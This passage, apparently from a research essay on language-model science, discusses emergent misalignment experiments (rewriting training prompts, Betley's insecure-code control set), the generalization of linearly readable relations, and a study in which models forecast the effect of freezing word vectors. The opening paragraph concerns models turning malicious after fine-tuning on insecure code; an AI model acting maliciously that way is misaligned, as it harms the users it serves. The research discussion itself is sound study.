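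Hunter and colleagues cite similar experiments with prompts. Rewriting the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behavior reduced emergent misalignment. Likewise, in Betley's control dataset, the user asked for insecure code, and the model did not become malicious. These predictions concern the direction of the change and don't depend on having seen the same dataset before, so they are closer to a causal account than the forecast from repeated runs.

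The linear readability of a relation correlates strongly with how well new relations built on it generalize. The correlation holds under several controls, but something else about well-organized knowledge could cause both. The equivalent test for linear readability would be to make a relation easier to read from the activations, for instance through extra training on related facts, and see whether new relations built on it generalize better.

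Zhao and colleagues tested language models' knowledge of training in this way. They trained 72 small networks, half of them with a code change that froze the word vectors from step 150. The forecaster saw only the part of the training curve before that step, so the curves could not show the effect of the change. Picking the network that was ahead at that point was right for 46 percent of the 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change, and both picked the network with the lower final loss in every pair.

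All 36 pairs contain the same change, with different settings and random seeds, so the perfect score is mostly one correct judgment repeated 36 times. That judgment follows from the general rule that a network with frozen parts tends to fit its data less well. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated the size of the effect, which is harder to get right from a general rule. It forecast that freezing the word vectors would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.
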